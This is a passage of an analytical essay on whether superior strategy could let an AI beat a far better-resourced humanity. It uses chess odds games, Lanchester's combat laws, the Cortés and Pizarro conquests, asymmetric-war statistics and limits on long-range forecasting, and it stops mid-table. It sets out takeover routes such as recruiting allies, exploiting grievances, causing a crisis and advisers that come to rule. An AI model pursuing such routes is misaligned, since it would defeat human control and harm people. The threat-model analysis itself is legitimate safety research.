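In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat Leela over 30 blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so Kaufman gave the players an extra second per move. Still, only one player came out ahead: Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating was over 2700, won by 20 to 14. The runner-up lost by 32 to 25. In the next challenge, Leela started without both knights, a slightly larger handicap, and the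 players went back to three minutes with no extra time.

One critic in the discussion of the queen-for-knight challenge objected that blitz proves nothing, because people make careless mistakes when they hurry. Kaufman replied that it is hard to persuade strong players to play long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in long games. The objection is a good reason to give the Jerusalem result more weight than the blitz results. But careless mistakes matter outside chess too, since governments often have to decide quickly.

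### Why it helps to expect mistakes

An ordinary chess engine chooses its moves as if the opponent will find the best reply. This works well with equal pieces. When the engine is a queen down, however, every move loses against perfect replies, so it ranks a move that sets a difficult trap little higher than one that doesn't. Searching for longer can even make it play worse against a human, because it rejects traps after finding refutations that the human would miss.

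Joshi (2025) measured this effect in *Search-contempt* and proposed a remedy. The engine briefly examines the opponent's possible replies, estimates how promising each one seems, and then stops updating those estimates. As it looks further ahead, it assumes that the opponent will choose replies in proportion to those estimates, including bad replies that looked good at first. It continues to improve its own moves as usual. The table shows how often each method won without a queen against the same opponent.

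| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

More computing time eventually made the ordinary engine play worse, but it kept improving the engine that accounted for mistakes. Against people online, accounting for mistakes added about 150 points.

Training also affects how large a disadvantage Leela can overcome. In Kaufman's discussion thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, one of the developers explained that Leela plays hundreds of thousands of games without one of its pieces against a program trained on human games. The two never swap sides, so Leela learns which moves people tend to miss.

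The resulting style would be unsound against an equal. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares it to rock-paper-scissors. Someone who picks each option at random a third of the time will break even in the long run, even against an opponent who always throws rock. To beat that opponent, a player has to throw paper more often and risk the opponent noticing. Leela takes a similar risk when it retreats a knight to a worse square to avoid a trade, or chooses an odd pawn arrangement that its opponents have never studied. The guessing game also rewarded players for predicting what others would actually do.

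Avoiding trades helps the side that is behind against any opponent, not just humans. Kaufman points out that it is better to be behind by nine to eight than by five to four.

Misjudging an opponent can lead to worse results, though. In Jerusalem, Leela treated its opponents as strong enough to score 50% against it with an extra rook, so it often accepted early draws against weaker players it would probably have beaten. An AI strategist would need a good model of the people it faced. It could learn a lot from what people have written, but it would have no equivalent of Leela's hundreds of thousands of practice games.

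### How much a knight is worth to a child

All of Leela's wins depend on human error, because a perfect player with an extra rook would never lose. This suggests that a piece should be worth less to people who make more errors, and Kaufman found that it is.

In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman estimated that a knight is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is near master level. Kaufman, who was rated about 2400, had often given knight odds to students and broke even with those rated around 1800. An 1800 player could give a knight to a 1400 player, a 1400 player to an 1100 player, and so on down. For an average eight-year-old, a knight was worth perhaps 50 points.

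The Elo formula turns these values into the scores that two equally good players could expect if one of them started without a knight.

| Weaker player's level | Value of a knight, in points | Score with the extra knight | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Master | 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| 1800 | 600 | 97% | 3% |
| 1400 | 400 | 91% | 9% |
| 1100 | 300 | 85% | 15% |
| 900 | 200 | 76% | 24% |
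| Average eight-year-old | 50 | 57% | 43% |

A chess master who starts without a knight has almost no chance against another master, but an eight-year-old who does so against another child is only a slight underdog, because the other child will probably soon lose a piece by accident.

This supports the low-bar argument better than human dominance does. If humans are poor strategists, they may also waste much of their advantage in numbers, money and weapons. The illustrative model used a fixed weight on resources, b, but Kaufman's estimates imply that b rises with the players' skill and is 20 times larger for masters than for eight-year-olds. In the resource-heavy version, where b was 2, the AI had a 0.4% chance of winning. If humans handled their resources so badly that b fell to 0.1, the AI's chance would rise to 55%.

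One objection is that b in that version already reflects how well humans use their resources, since it has to account for their victory over other animals. But wolves and gorillas couldn't set traps for human armies or mislead human governments. A cleverer opponent might provoke many more mistakes than they did, as Leela does in chess.

We also don't know where human governments and armies would fall on a scale from eight-year-olds to masters. We can place a chess player on that scale by watching many games against opponents of known strength, but nobody has a comparable rating for running a country.

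titotal's experiment provides a more encouraging example for humans. An 1100 player is much closer to the children than to the masters, and yet an extra queen was enough to beat Stockfish nine times out of ten. The advantage was large, and there was a simple way to use it, which was to keep trading pieces. Resources that take little skill to use keep their value even for clumsy players. Cutting the power to a data centre, for example, takes less skill than running a long campaign of sabotage against a hidden opponent.

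But titotal might not have managed this against Leela. Kaufman says that players below FIDE Master level (a rating of 2300, about 1,200 points above titotal's) generally can't win a blitz match against Leela even when it has no queen. Some of the difference comes from the speed of blitz, but the comparison suggests that early results against an engine unsuited to odds games can make an advantage look much safer than it is.

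### From chess pieces to armies

Chess probably exaggerates the importance of a modest shortage. A rook is worth five of the 39 points of material each side starts with, so a side missing one still has about seven-eighths of its opponent's material. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that its engine, playing without a rook, would be evenly matched in slow games with a player rated about 2400. If the engine would be rated about 3500 with all its pieces, losing the rook lowers its rating by 1,100 points. An army with seven soldiers for every eight of the enemy's would probably be at a much smaller disadvantage. titotal agrees that humans would need far more than a 30% advantage over a hostile AI, since generals have won battles against much larger armies.

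The British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a way to calculate the effect of numbers in battle in 1916. Suppose a Green army of G soldiers fights a Red army of R soldiers, and everyone can aim at everyone else. Each Green soldier puts g enemies out of action per hour, and each Red soldier puts r out of action. The armies then shrink at these rates:

dG/dt = −rR

dR/dt = −gG

To see who wins, we can look at how gG² and rR² change. The first changes at a rate of 2gG × dG/dt, which is −2grGR. The second changes at a rate of 2rR × dR/dt, which is also −2grGR. Since both fall at the same rate, the difference between them never changes:

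gG² − rR² = constant

Green wins if this difference is positive at the start, because Red runs out of soldiers first, and Red wins if it is negative. An army's strength is therefore its effectiveness per soldier multiplied by the square of its number of soldiers, which is why people call this Lanchester's square law.

If Red has three times as many soldiers as Green, R² is nine times G², so each Green soldier has to be nine times as effective as each Red soldier (g = 9r) for an even fight. The factor is nine because three times as many Red soldiers are shooting, and each is a third as likely to be Green's target. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) adds that an army at exactly the break-even point doesn't win, because both sides gradually shrink to nothing, so Green needs slightly more than nine times Red's effectiveness to win.

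If the two sides were equally effective, 3,000 soldiers would wipe out 1,000 and lose only about 170 of their own.

Numbers matter less when soldiers can't attack the same opponent together. In a series of duels, the extra soldiers have to wait for an opponent to become free. *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* applies the same distinction to animals. Individual fighting ability may decide a battle fought one-on-one, while group size can matter disproportionately when several animals attack one.

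For duels, or for fire aimed at an area instead of at particular soldiers, Lanchester used a different pair of equations in which each side's losses depend on both armies' numbers:

dG/dt = −rGR

dR/dt = −gGR

Multiplying the first equation by g and the second by r makes the right-hand sides equal, so gG − rR stays constant. This is the linear law, under which an army outnumbered three to one needs only three times its enemy's effectiveness. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) notes that an army can make up for poor fighting skill with a small increase in numbers under the square law, but not under the linear law.

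| Size of the larger army compared with the smaller | Effectiveness the smaller army needs, linear law | Effectiveness the smaller army needs, square law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 3 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 10 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 20 times | 20 times | 400 times |

The last row corresponds to the illustrative AI, which has a twentieth of humanity's resources. If open conflict with humans followed the square law, each unit of the AI's forces would have to be 400 times as effective as a human unit. Effectiveness includes weapons and training as well as good decisions, so better strategy would have to supply only part of this advantage.

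Strategy can also change which battles take place. Suppose Green's 1,000 soldiers can fight Red's 3,000 as three separate groups of 1,000, one after another. Each group destroys only a ninth as much of Green's fighting strength as the whole Red army would, so Green needs three times Red's effectiveness instead of nine, the same gain as tripling the effectiveness of every Green soldier.

### How well do the laws fit?

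Lanchester's laws describe real battles poorly. Researchers have applied them to the Second World War battles of Iwo Jima, Kursk and the Ardennes, and to the current war in Ukraine. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) calls the results for individual battles unsatisfactory and attributes this to the large role of chance in combat.

*The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) compares the square law with a newer model. For the German force at Kursk, a huge 1943 battle with the Soviet Union, the square law was less accurate than guessing the average every day. It did better for American forces on Iwo Jima, where in one of three tests it explained about as much of the variation as the newer model. The basic equations leave out reinforcements, and the Japanese garrison on Iwo Jima received none.

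The figure of nine is not a reliable estimate for any actual war. Some analysts use a power of 1.5 as a compromise between the two laws, which would lower the figure to a little over five. The equations are more useful for showing that the disadvantage of being outnumbered depends on how many of the larger side's fighters can take part at once.

Larger groups may also struggle to use their full numbers. *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* reviews studies of fights between groups of animals and finds that the larger group usually wins. Vervet monkeys are an exception. Their larger groups spread out more, and groups that spread out win fewer encounters. In the paper's mathematical model, the difficulty of coordinating can cancel the whole advantage of numbers. Humans are a very large group with many governments that distrust one another, so an AI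 might never face more than a fraction of their combined strength.

Like the illustrative model, chess and Lanchester's equations fix each side's resources at the start. Chess players can regain a piece only by promoting a pawn, and armies in the basic equations can only shrink. A real opponent can add to its resources. One of titotal's readers pointed out that computer opponents in strategy games often get huge extra resources at the harder settings, and that experienced human players reliably beat them anyway. In many of these games, players gather resources and build armies during play, so a skilled player has time to make up for a poor start.

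titotal expects secrecy, betrayal and new technology to help the more intelligent side in the real world. But the shortage could also be far greater than a queen, particularly if people discovered a hostile AI early.

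## Have better strategists conquered larger opponents?

Real conquerors can recruit, unlike chess engines or the armies in Lanchester's models. In the early sixteenth century, a few small European forces took over regions with thousands of times as many people, gathering most of their strength along the way. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued that an AI with a modest lead over humans might do the same. Kokotajlo, then at the research group AI Impacts, is not a historian, and his essay started a long argument about why the Europeans won.

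### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and more than 200,000 of them lived in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés entered the city as a guest, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for several months. The campaign was illegal under Spanish law, and the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés defeated it in a surprise attack and added the survivors to his army.

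While Cortés was away, his men massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. The Spaniards fought their way out in the summer of 1520 with heavy losses and took refuge in Tlaxcala, a rival of the Aztecs. Smallpox then swept through the country. Cortés attacked the capital in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous warriors, and it fell that August.

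Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The Inca empire was bigger than the Aztec one, but an epidemic and a civil war had weakened it. Pizarro arranged a peaceful meeting with the emperor, Atahualpa, then killed his retinue and captured him. Inca officials kept obeying their emperor, so for months Pizarro could give orders through him. He later had Atahualpa killed, allied with some Inca generals and took the capital, Cuzco. Rebellions continued for decades, and the Spanish did not gain complete control until 1572.

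In 1506 Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan to take over the trade of the Indian Ocean by seizing its most important ports. He had largely succeeded by 1513, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers at a time. In several battles, his enemies had more cannons than he did.

### The argument from a small edge

The conquerors were never stronger than the rest of the world combined. They began with a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources, knew little about the places they invaded, and fought one another. Pizarro's men had a civil war in the middle of conquering Peru. Kokotajlo was answering people who think an AI would need godlike powers to take over, because it would start in a laboratory with little money and no army and would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

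Cortés and Pizarro had better weapons than their opponents, but Kokotajlo doubts that weapons alone explain their victories. He imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and sailing home. Those warriors would probably not have conquered Mexico, he suggests, because they would have lacked the Spaniards' strategic and diplomatic cunning. Cortés and Pizarro knew whom to recruit, which promises they could break and how to talk their way out of situations that looked hopeless.

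In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as a process of persuading people to obey you. Each victory brings new allies who help win the next one, so a conqueror doesn't have to beat everybody at once.

The Spaniards' edge in technology may have been larger than Kokotajlo first thought. In a later forum thread, *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he checked predictions he had made against a 1,400-page history of the two American conquests, which he had since read. He now ranked horses as the most important Spanish technology, followed by steel armour, steel weapons and guns. A small fleet that the Spaniards built on the lake around Tenochtitlan may also have been essential. The Aztecs learned quickly from each defeat, but they never really mastered the pike, which was probably their best defence against cavalry. But many Spaniards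 gave up their metal armour for the Aztecs' padded cloth, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

### How much did smallpox do?

Several readers objected that disease rather than cunning destroyed the American empires. One of them, Matthew Barnett, argued that the real lesson was how much damage a pandemic can do, and that people worried about AI should worry about engineered viruses.

Kokotajlo replied that Afonso won without help from disease. He also argued that an epidemic can't explain victories against such long odds. If disease kills 90% of a population 10,000 times the size of an invading force, the survivors still outnumber the invaders 1,000 to one.

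Barnett disputed this arithmetic. He said a society that loses nine-tenths of its people keeps less than a tenth of its power, because its chain of command falls apart. And Afonso took ports, not whole civilizations.

The order of events in Mexico supports Kokotajlo's argument. Cortés had already ruled through the emperor and won over many allies before smallpox arrived, and the disease killed his allies as well as his enemies. Even so, after reading the history, Kokotajlo estimated only that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of succeeding without the disease, and possibly more than 50%. By that estimate, smallpox could well have decided the outcome.

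In Peru, the epidemic helped start the civil war. Kokotajlo thinks any civil war would have served Pizarro just as well, and that civil wars are common. He briefly added a caveat to his essay, saying that such conquests are possible "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew it after reading three books on the subject. The caveat still seems right for Peru, but it is not very reassuring, since an AI could wait for a crisis or cause one.

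### Skill or borrowed numbers?

In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, at most one in 80 of the soldiers on Cortés's side was Spanish. Kokotajlo estimates that there were between 80,000 and 300,000 defenders. The estimates for the two armies allow anything from an Aztec advantage of almost four to one to an advantage for Cortés of two and a half to one.

The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, describes the search for native allies as a standard procedure of Spanish conquest throughout the Americas. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and besieged Cuzco. Restall thinks Manco would probably have destroyed Pizarro's forces if they had had no Andean allies. These allies numbered fewer than 1,000 at first, but more than 4,000 later in the siege, after two of Manco's brothers changed sides.

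These allies had plans of their own. The Tlaxcalans wanted to bring down the Aztecs, and they could reasonably have thought they were using Cortés. In Guatemala, two rival Maya peoples sent ambassadors to Mexico City before the Spaniards came to conquer them.

What the conquest implies depends heavily on whether recruiting allies counts as skill. If it does, we should compare Cortés's original 500 men with 200,000 Aztec warriors, which gives him a log resource ratio of about −6. For an even chance of winning, he would have needed a skill gap of 1.5 in the skill-heavy version of the illustrative model, or 24 in the resource-heavy version. Nobody thinks that Cortés was eight times as far ahead of the Aztecs as humans are ahead of other animals, so his victory would be strong evidence for the skill-heavy version. But if we treat his allies as resources that were already available to him, the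 ratio is close to 0, and he needed hardly any lead in skill.

The best way to choose between these readings is to look at similar expeditions elsewhere. In Yucatán, Spaniards led by the Montejo family looked for rivalries to exploit, as Cortés had done, but they formed only unreliable alliances with Maya noble families and never controlled the whole peninsula. A participant in the discussion of *predictions questions about conquistadors* suggested that the Maya were more resilient because they were already divided into smaller groups, without a single emperor to kidnap or a hated capital for everyone to attack.

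Recruiting allies therefore required both skill and an opponent with many enemies. A good diplomat can use a grievance more easily than create one. Humanity has many grievances, and Kokotajlo imagines an AI takeover as a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, after which the advisers turn out to be in charge. Humanity also has nearly 200 governments, which makes it more like the Maya than the Incas.

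Some of the conquerors' outside help came from Europe. Kokotajlo says the conquests went ahead more or less without support from home, but Cortés finished with twice as many Spaniards as he had landed with, despite heavy losses, and many of them came from the force sent to arrest him. Kokotajlo accepts that Afonso received more reinforcements than Cortés or Pizarro, and that those two may have got their first audiences because they claimed to speak for a powerful king, a kind of backer that an AI acting alone would not have.

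### The expeditions that failed

Three spectacular victories are weak evidence if they are picked from a few thousand years of war. Kokotajlo replies that his three conquerors all came from the same corner of Europe within a generation, and that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two biggest in the Americas. If luck explained their victories, he argues, there should be many failed attempts for each success.

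When an audience member asked about failures, the speaker guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. He also thought it likely that some early attempts on India had failed. His estimate is rough, and expeditions that vanished in the jungle are easy to miss.

The participant who pointed to the Maya also cited the Portuguese, who achieved nothing of note in Japan and even less in China, had a weak hold on East African ports, and were one minor power among many in India. The participant recommended Restall, the historian John Thornton, and J. C. Sharman's *Empires of the Weak*, and warned against calling these campaigns conquests. In 1800, China was still a major power and Europeans in Africa depended on local rulers, and people did not expect Europe to dominate the world by 1890.

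The Spaniards also governed through local nobles and existing systems of tribute for years after their victories, so they did not immediately control most people's lives. Kokotajlo replied that the important date is when the defenders lose their last realistic chance to drive the invaders out. This is a good answer for AI, because its continued need for human officials would be little comfort if people could no longer remove the AI.

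A harder objection to answer is that Europeans failed in China with much the same ships, guns and cunning as they had in Malacca, the Malay port that Afonso captured. Those advantages therefore can't fully explain the European conquests.

### When the weaker side avoids a straight fight

Larger collections of wars give a less dramatic picture. Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005) covers two centuries of wars between very unequal sides. He divides strategies into direct ones, which try to destroy the enemy's armed forces, and indirect ones, which try to destroy the enemy's will to fight. Conventional attack and defence are direct, while guerrilla warfare and what he calls barbarism, such as deliberate attacks on civilians, are indirect.

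His theory is that the stronger side usually wins when both sides take the same approach, because each then uses its full strength against the other. If they take opposite approaches, the stronger side may spend years chasing an enemy who avoids battle. Warbird Forum's *The Only War We've Got* gives an example of each. Ethiopian warriors met the Italian army in open battle and lost, while Vietnamese guerrillas avoided the large sweeps American troops made to find them.

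The French Ministry of Defence (2013), in a summary of the book, gives the results for wars between 1800 and 2003.

| | Wars | Stronger side won | Weaker side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same approach | 151 | 77% | 23% |
| Opposite approaches | 22 | 36% | 64% |

The weaker side's odds of winning were about six times better when the two sides used different approaches. If the weaker side's leaders could simply choose the approach, that one strategic decision would have a very large effect.

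Weaker sides often couldn't fight as guerrillas, however, because guerrillas need somewhere to hide and people willing to feed them. Perhaps they avoided a straight fight mainly where they had mountains and friendly villages, in which case their success was partly due to those resources. Or many leaders may have overlooked a better strategy, since the two sides' approaches differed in only 22 of the 173 wars. That would suggest considerable room for improvement in human strategy, but we can't tell from the figures which explanation is right.

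The sample is also small. The weaker side won 14 of those 22 wars, which is consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 43% to 80%. Most of the weaker sides' victories, 35 of 49, came in wars where both sides took the same approach.

Much also depends on how researchers classify a war. Strength in this data is population multiplied by the size of the armed forces, and a war counts only if one side scores at least ten times as high as the other. A country with a little over three times as many people and soldiers as its opponent meets that threshold, a much smaller gap than the one Cortés faced. Strategies also change during a war, and a researcher who has to give a ten-year conflict a single label already knows who won, which may bias the choice.

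Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* leaves out the few wars in which the balance of forces shifted dramatically towards equality. This is a particular problem for using its data to study takeovers, because it would exclude a conqueror who lands with 500 men and later attacks the capital with 100,000.

Wars between unequal sides are better evidence about survival than about dominance. A weak side fighting at home can win by holding out until the stronger one gives up. According to an article from the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, wars in which the two sides took opposite approaches lasted significantly longer, and the weaker side uses the extra time as leverage. North Vietnam outlasted the United States but never came close to ruling it. An AI that hid from its opponents might survive in the same way, but it would need to do something else to take control.

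### Do size and wealth predict who wins?

In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that the usual measures of a country's strength predict military outcomes no better than a coin toss. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) explains that Biddle sorted theories of victory into those about numbers, technology and force employment. He found no convincing evidence for any of them, including Lanchester's laws and the old rule that an attacker needs three soldiers for every defender.

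Biddle uses "force employment" to mean the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses its soldiers and weapons. He argues that since the First World War, firepower has been so deadly that massed troops die if they cross open ground. Armies survive by spreading out and using cover. Some soldiers fire to keep the enemy pinned down while small groups advance, and commanders hold reserves well behind the front. Biddle calls this the modern system. Mastering it lets a larger army make good use of its extra soldiers, whom it might otherwise lose before they could affect the fighting.

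Iraq in 1991 is his example of a well-equipped army that fought badly. Before that war, American experts predicted US casualties with methods ranging from computer models to historical analogies. The closest estimate was more than twice the true figure, and most were more than ten times too high.

The coin-toss claim needs some qualification, because lists of wars leave out many of the easiest victories, which were won without fighting. Even when wars do happen, size predicts the winner reasonably well if the gap is large. In the wars Arreguín-Toft studied, the stronger side won 72% overall.

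Wealth per person may also be a better guide to military success than total size. The Wilson Quarterly's *Measuring Military Might* (2010) reports on the political scientist Michael Beckley's study of several hundred battles fought from 1898 to 1987. Soldier for soldier, armies from more developed economies consistently fought better than those from poorer ones. Democracy, Western culture and good relations between generals and politicians seemed to add little once he took development into account. If he is right, much of what looks like military skill depends on the wealth of the society behind the army.

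There is evidence that money itself helps to win conflicts. Federle, Rohner and Schularick (2025), in *Who Wins Wars?*, studied 742 cases between 1977 and 2013 in which one country threatened or used force against another. They looked at sudden changes in the world prices of each country's exports. Countries usually can't control these prices, so a windfall is unlikely to result from good government or clever generals. Libya, for example, won a war against Chad while oil prices were rising and lost another after they collapsed.

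A windfall worth 10% of a country's economy raised its chance of winning instead of drawing by 3.2 percentage points. Only about a tenth of that money reached the armed forces. Assuming money helps only through military spending, Federle and colleagues calculate that extra military spending worth 10% of the economy would add about 32 points. That increase would triple the military budget of a typical country in conflict. Only 1.4% of the cases were full-scale wars, so the estimate applies mainly to smaller confrontations.

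Resources may matter more the longer a war lasts. Germany defeated France quickly in 1940, though most German planners had expected a long struggle. But the economic historian Mark Harrison observes that the side that supplied the most military resources won the Second World War. A better strategist with fewer resources would want to win quickly, or to capture resources early enough to use them, as Cortés did.

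### Experience that others had gained

The conquerors' lead in strategic skill is hard to find once we allow for what each side knew. Kokotajlo predicted that the history would show the Aztecs to be less cunning diplomats, but he scored the result as unclear. The Aztecs made mistakes, such as failing to ambush Cortés on the causeways into their capital, but they had excellent intelligence about him from the moment he entered their territory.

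The Incas made the clearest blunders, in Peru, though Atahualpa may have reasoned well from what he knew. His retinue walked unarmed into an ambush, and the empire kept obeying him after the Spanish captured him. Pizarro had interviewed Cortés before he set out, while the Incas had never heard of the fall of the Aztecs.

In reply to the charge of cherry-picking, Kokotajlo also argues that the commanders had experience their opponents lacked, because it would be too great a coincidence for one small region to produce so many exceptional commanders at once. The Portuguese had spent more than a century sailing around Africa, capturing ports and building forts, and each expedition could learn from the last. This accumulated knowledge could make even fairly ordinary commanders very effective.

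These conquests are good evidence against the strictest form of the high-bar argument, in which an agent must start with as many resources as its opponents. They are much weaker evidence that strategic skill brings high returns, because the winners had better weapons, better information and a society's accumulated practice all at once.

Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might do for an AI what experience did for the conquerors. It might, but the Incas' greatest weakness was that they had no idea what such an invader would do. Japan was better informed in the 1850s, when Western powers with far superior ships and guns forced it to open its ports. Its leaders knew how Britain had defeated China a decade earlier, and within a few decades they had built a modern army and kept their country independent.

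## How much room is there above human strategy?

However much skill matters in war and politics, an AI can use better strategy to dominate humans only if strategy much better than theirs is possible. It clearly was possible in the beer game, where following a simple rule cost a tenth of what the human teams spent. But that game covers only months of simulated time and its rules never change, while a struggle for control of the world could go on for years. Barak and Edelman argue that there is little room to plan better than people already do over such long periods.

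### Errors that grow

Their argument depends on the planning horizon, which is how far ahead someone must plan. They compare long-term planning to weather forecasting. Detailed computer models of the atmosphere predict the weather a few days ahead far better than simple rules do. This advantage shrinks for longer forecasts, and after a few weeks the models are about as accurate as the average for the time of year.

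The advantage shrinks because small errors grow. Nobody can measure wind and temperature everywhere, so every weather forecast starts slightly wrong, and the atmosphere magnifies the error. Suppose the error doubles every two days.

| Starting error, as a share of the error that makes a forecast useless | Days before the forecast is useless |
|---|---|
| A tenth | 7 |
| A hundredth | 13 |
| A thousandth | 20 |
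| A millionth | 40 |

Making the initial measurements ten times more accurate extends a weather forecast by only about a week. A forecaster whose measurements are a thousand times more accurate than a rival's can predict the weather 20 days further ahead, which is useful but of little help in planning for next year's harvest.

Barak and Edelman expect business and politics to behave similarly, because both involve many people who are hard to predict. Past some point, the best anyone can do is follow a simple rule, such as assuming that growth will return to its average. That takes limited skill, so a superhuman planner would do no better than a sensible person.

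### The engineer and the chief executive

Barak and Edelman therefore expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive. Before building a bridge, engineers can check whether the design will carry the required load, but the only sure way to find out whether a company's ten-year strategy works is to follow it for ten years.

They also doubt that a board would trust an AI chief executive. A chess engine may sacrifice its queen because it has worked out an answer to every reply, and there may be no shorter explanation of why the move is good. With a business strategy of that kind, managers would have to follow the AI blindly for years. An AI adviser could instead recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the managers could check whether their share rose.

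Long horizons make training harder too. Reinforcement learning works poorly when the reward comes only after many steps, because most attempts fail before reaching it. If each step has a 5% chance of ruining the attempt, 36% of attempts survive 20 steps but only 0.6% survive 100. This is a good reason to expect AI to learn long-term strategy slowly, but it isn't evidence that people are already close to the best possible strategy, since human leaders have the same difficulty and get far fewer attempts.

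One reader of the essay objected that the two kinds of work are not so different. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. Meanwhile, many companies focus on the next quarter and many politicians on the next election. If that reader is right, an AI that was good only at short-term work could still do much of a leader's job.

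### Which tasks have headroom?

Grace takes a less definite view than Barak and Edelman, and sorts tasks by how much room they seem to leave above human performance.

| Headroom | Kind of task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Little | People already come close to the best possible result | Solving a Rubik's cube |
| Little | People already get most of the value | Designing forks |
| Little | Doing better soon becomes impossible | Forecasting the weather much further ahead |
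| A lot | The aim is to beat an opponent | Arguing a court case |
| A lot | Working twice as fast is twice as good, and thinking takes up most of the time | Research that needs few experiments |
| A lot | The best possible result is far beyond anything people have seen | Chess, perhaps |
| A lot | People use inefficient methods | Economics, which Grace thinks about using intuitions about water |

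Strategy belongs in both halves of the table. A war is hard to predict, like the weather, but a general only has to do better than the enemy. Grace guesses that there is a lot of room above human performance in the areas that matter, but considers it an open question.

Getting better at beating an opponent is also unlike most improvements, because there may be no more to win. If brilliant AI prosecutors face equally brilliant AI defence lawyers, the courts may reach much the same verdicts as before. Grace imagines the same happening with advertising, as people learn to resist better adverts, and with business strategy, after a few rounds of attack and defence. In each case the improvements cancel out only if both sides get them.

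### Planning without seeing far ahead

Most replies from Barak and Edelman's critics start from the idea that a strategist doesn't need to predict the distant future.

Predicting slightly further ahead than the opponent may be enough to win. In June 1944, Allied forecasters predicted a short break in the storms over the English Channel. German commanders expected the bad weather to rule out an invasion, and the landings in Normandy caught some of them away from their posts. The forecast gave the Allies an advantage even though neither side could have predicted the weather for July.

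Small advantages in foresight also add up when an agent can use them repeatedly. Someone with a 52% chance of winning each even-money bet will be ahead about 62% of the time after 100 bets, and about 89% of the time after 1,000. An AI that was slightly better than other investors at predicting prices could become very rich. A small advantage helps less in a struggle that happens only once, unless the AI has spent its winnings preparing for it.

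An agent can also deal with uncertainty by hedging or by taking control. A shipping company can't predict which port will close next year, but it can sign contracts with several. If it doubts that its fuel supplier will deliver, it can buy the supplier. Money and allies are useful in almost any future, so an agent can gather them without knowing what it will need them for. People differ enormously in how well they do this, even if it is a simple rule that humans have followed for thousands of years.

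The most convincing reply is that planners can revise a plan as events unfold.

 

Suppose currents push a ship about a kilometre off course each day, to one side or the other at random. A crew that sets its course once and never checks it will typically be about 10 kilometres off after 100 days, while a crew that corrects its course every day will be about one kilometre off. The error depends on the time between corrections and hardly on the length of the voyage.

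In the same way, an AI that was much better than people at planning the next week could pursue a ten-year goal one good week at a time. Barak and Edelman already expect AI to excel at short-term work, so this reply uses a premise they accept. The reply is weaker for decisions that can't be reversed, such as an invasion, because they have to be right the first time. It is also weaker when feedback is slow, because corrections depend on it. A company can find out within a week whether its sales rose, but not whether its brand will survive the decade.

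Finally, the argument may imply that skill brings no advantage in long-term planning. Experienced leaders would then do no better than beginners, which few people believe. Barak and Edelman can answer that skill helps up to a limit, which good planners reach and beginners don't. But that limit would have to lie near the top of the human range, and they have little direct evidence that it does. The modest test scores of Swedish leaders don't show where the limit lies, because those tests didn't measure strategy.

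### Experts and superforecasters

Forecasting is a better test, because researchers can score thousands of predictions against what happened. It is only one part of strategy, but it is the part the planning-horizon argument depends on.

Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going. Tetlock then collected predictions from 284 experts over about two decades. The average expert did little better than random guessing, and worse than simple statistical rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Their accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away.

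Tetlock's later work showed that these experts had not reached the limit of forecasting accuracy, although their results seem to support Barak and Edelman. In 2011 an American intelligence research agency began a forecasting tournament, and a team led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers. The best 2% were called superforecasters. Tetlock and Dan Gardner's 2015 book *Superforecasting* reports that they were more accurate 300 days before an event than ordinary volunteers were 100 days before it.

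Tetlock advises forecasters to concentrate on questions of medium difficulty, because simple rules are enough for the easiest questions and nobody can do better than chance on the hardest. Barak and Edelman quote this advice to support their view that extra ability is wasted outside the middle range. But the range depends on the forecaster, since a superforecaster may be able to answer a question that an ordinary volunteer can't.

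### AI catches up

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They thought much of the error in such forecasts was unavoidable and trained people were already close to the limit of accuracy. In chess, by contrast, human weaknesses had left machines plenty of room to do better.

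The evidence at the time supported their view. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In the second quarter of 2025, it found that the professionals were clearly better. If the teams had been equally good, the chance of so large a lead would have been about 1 in 100,000. A year later the lead had almost disappeared.

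| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
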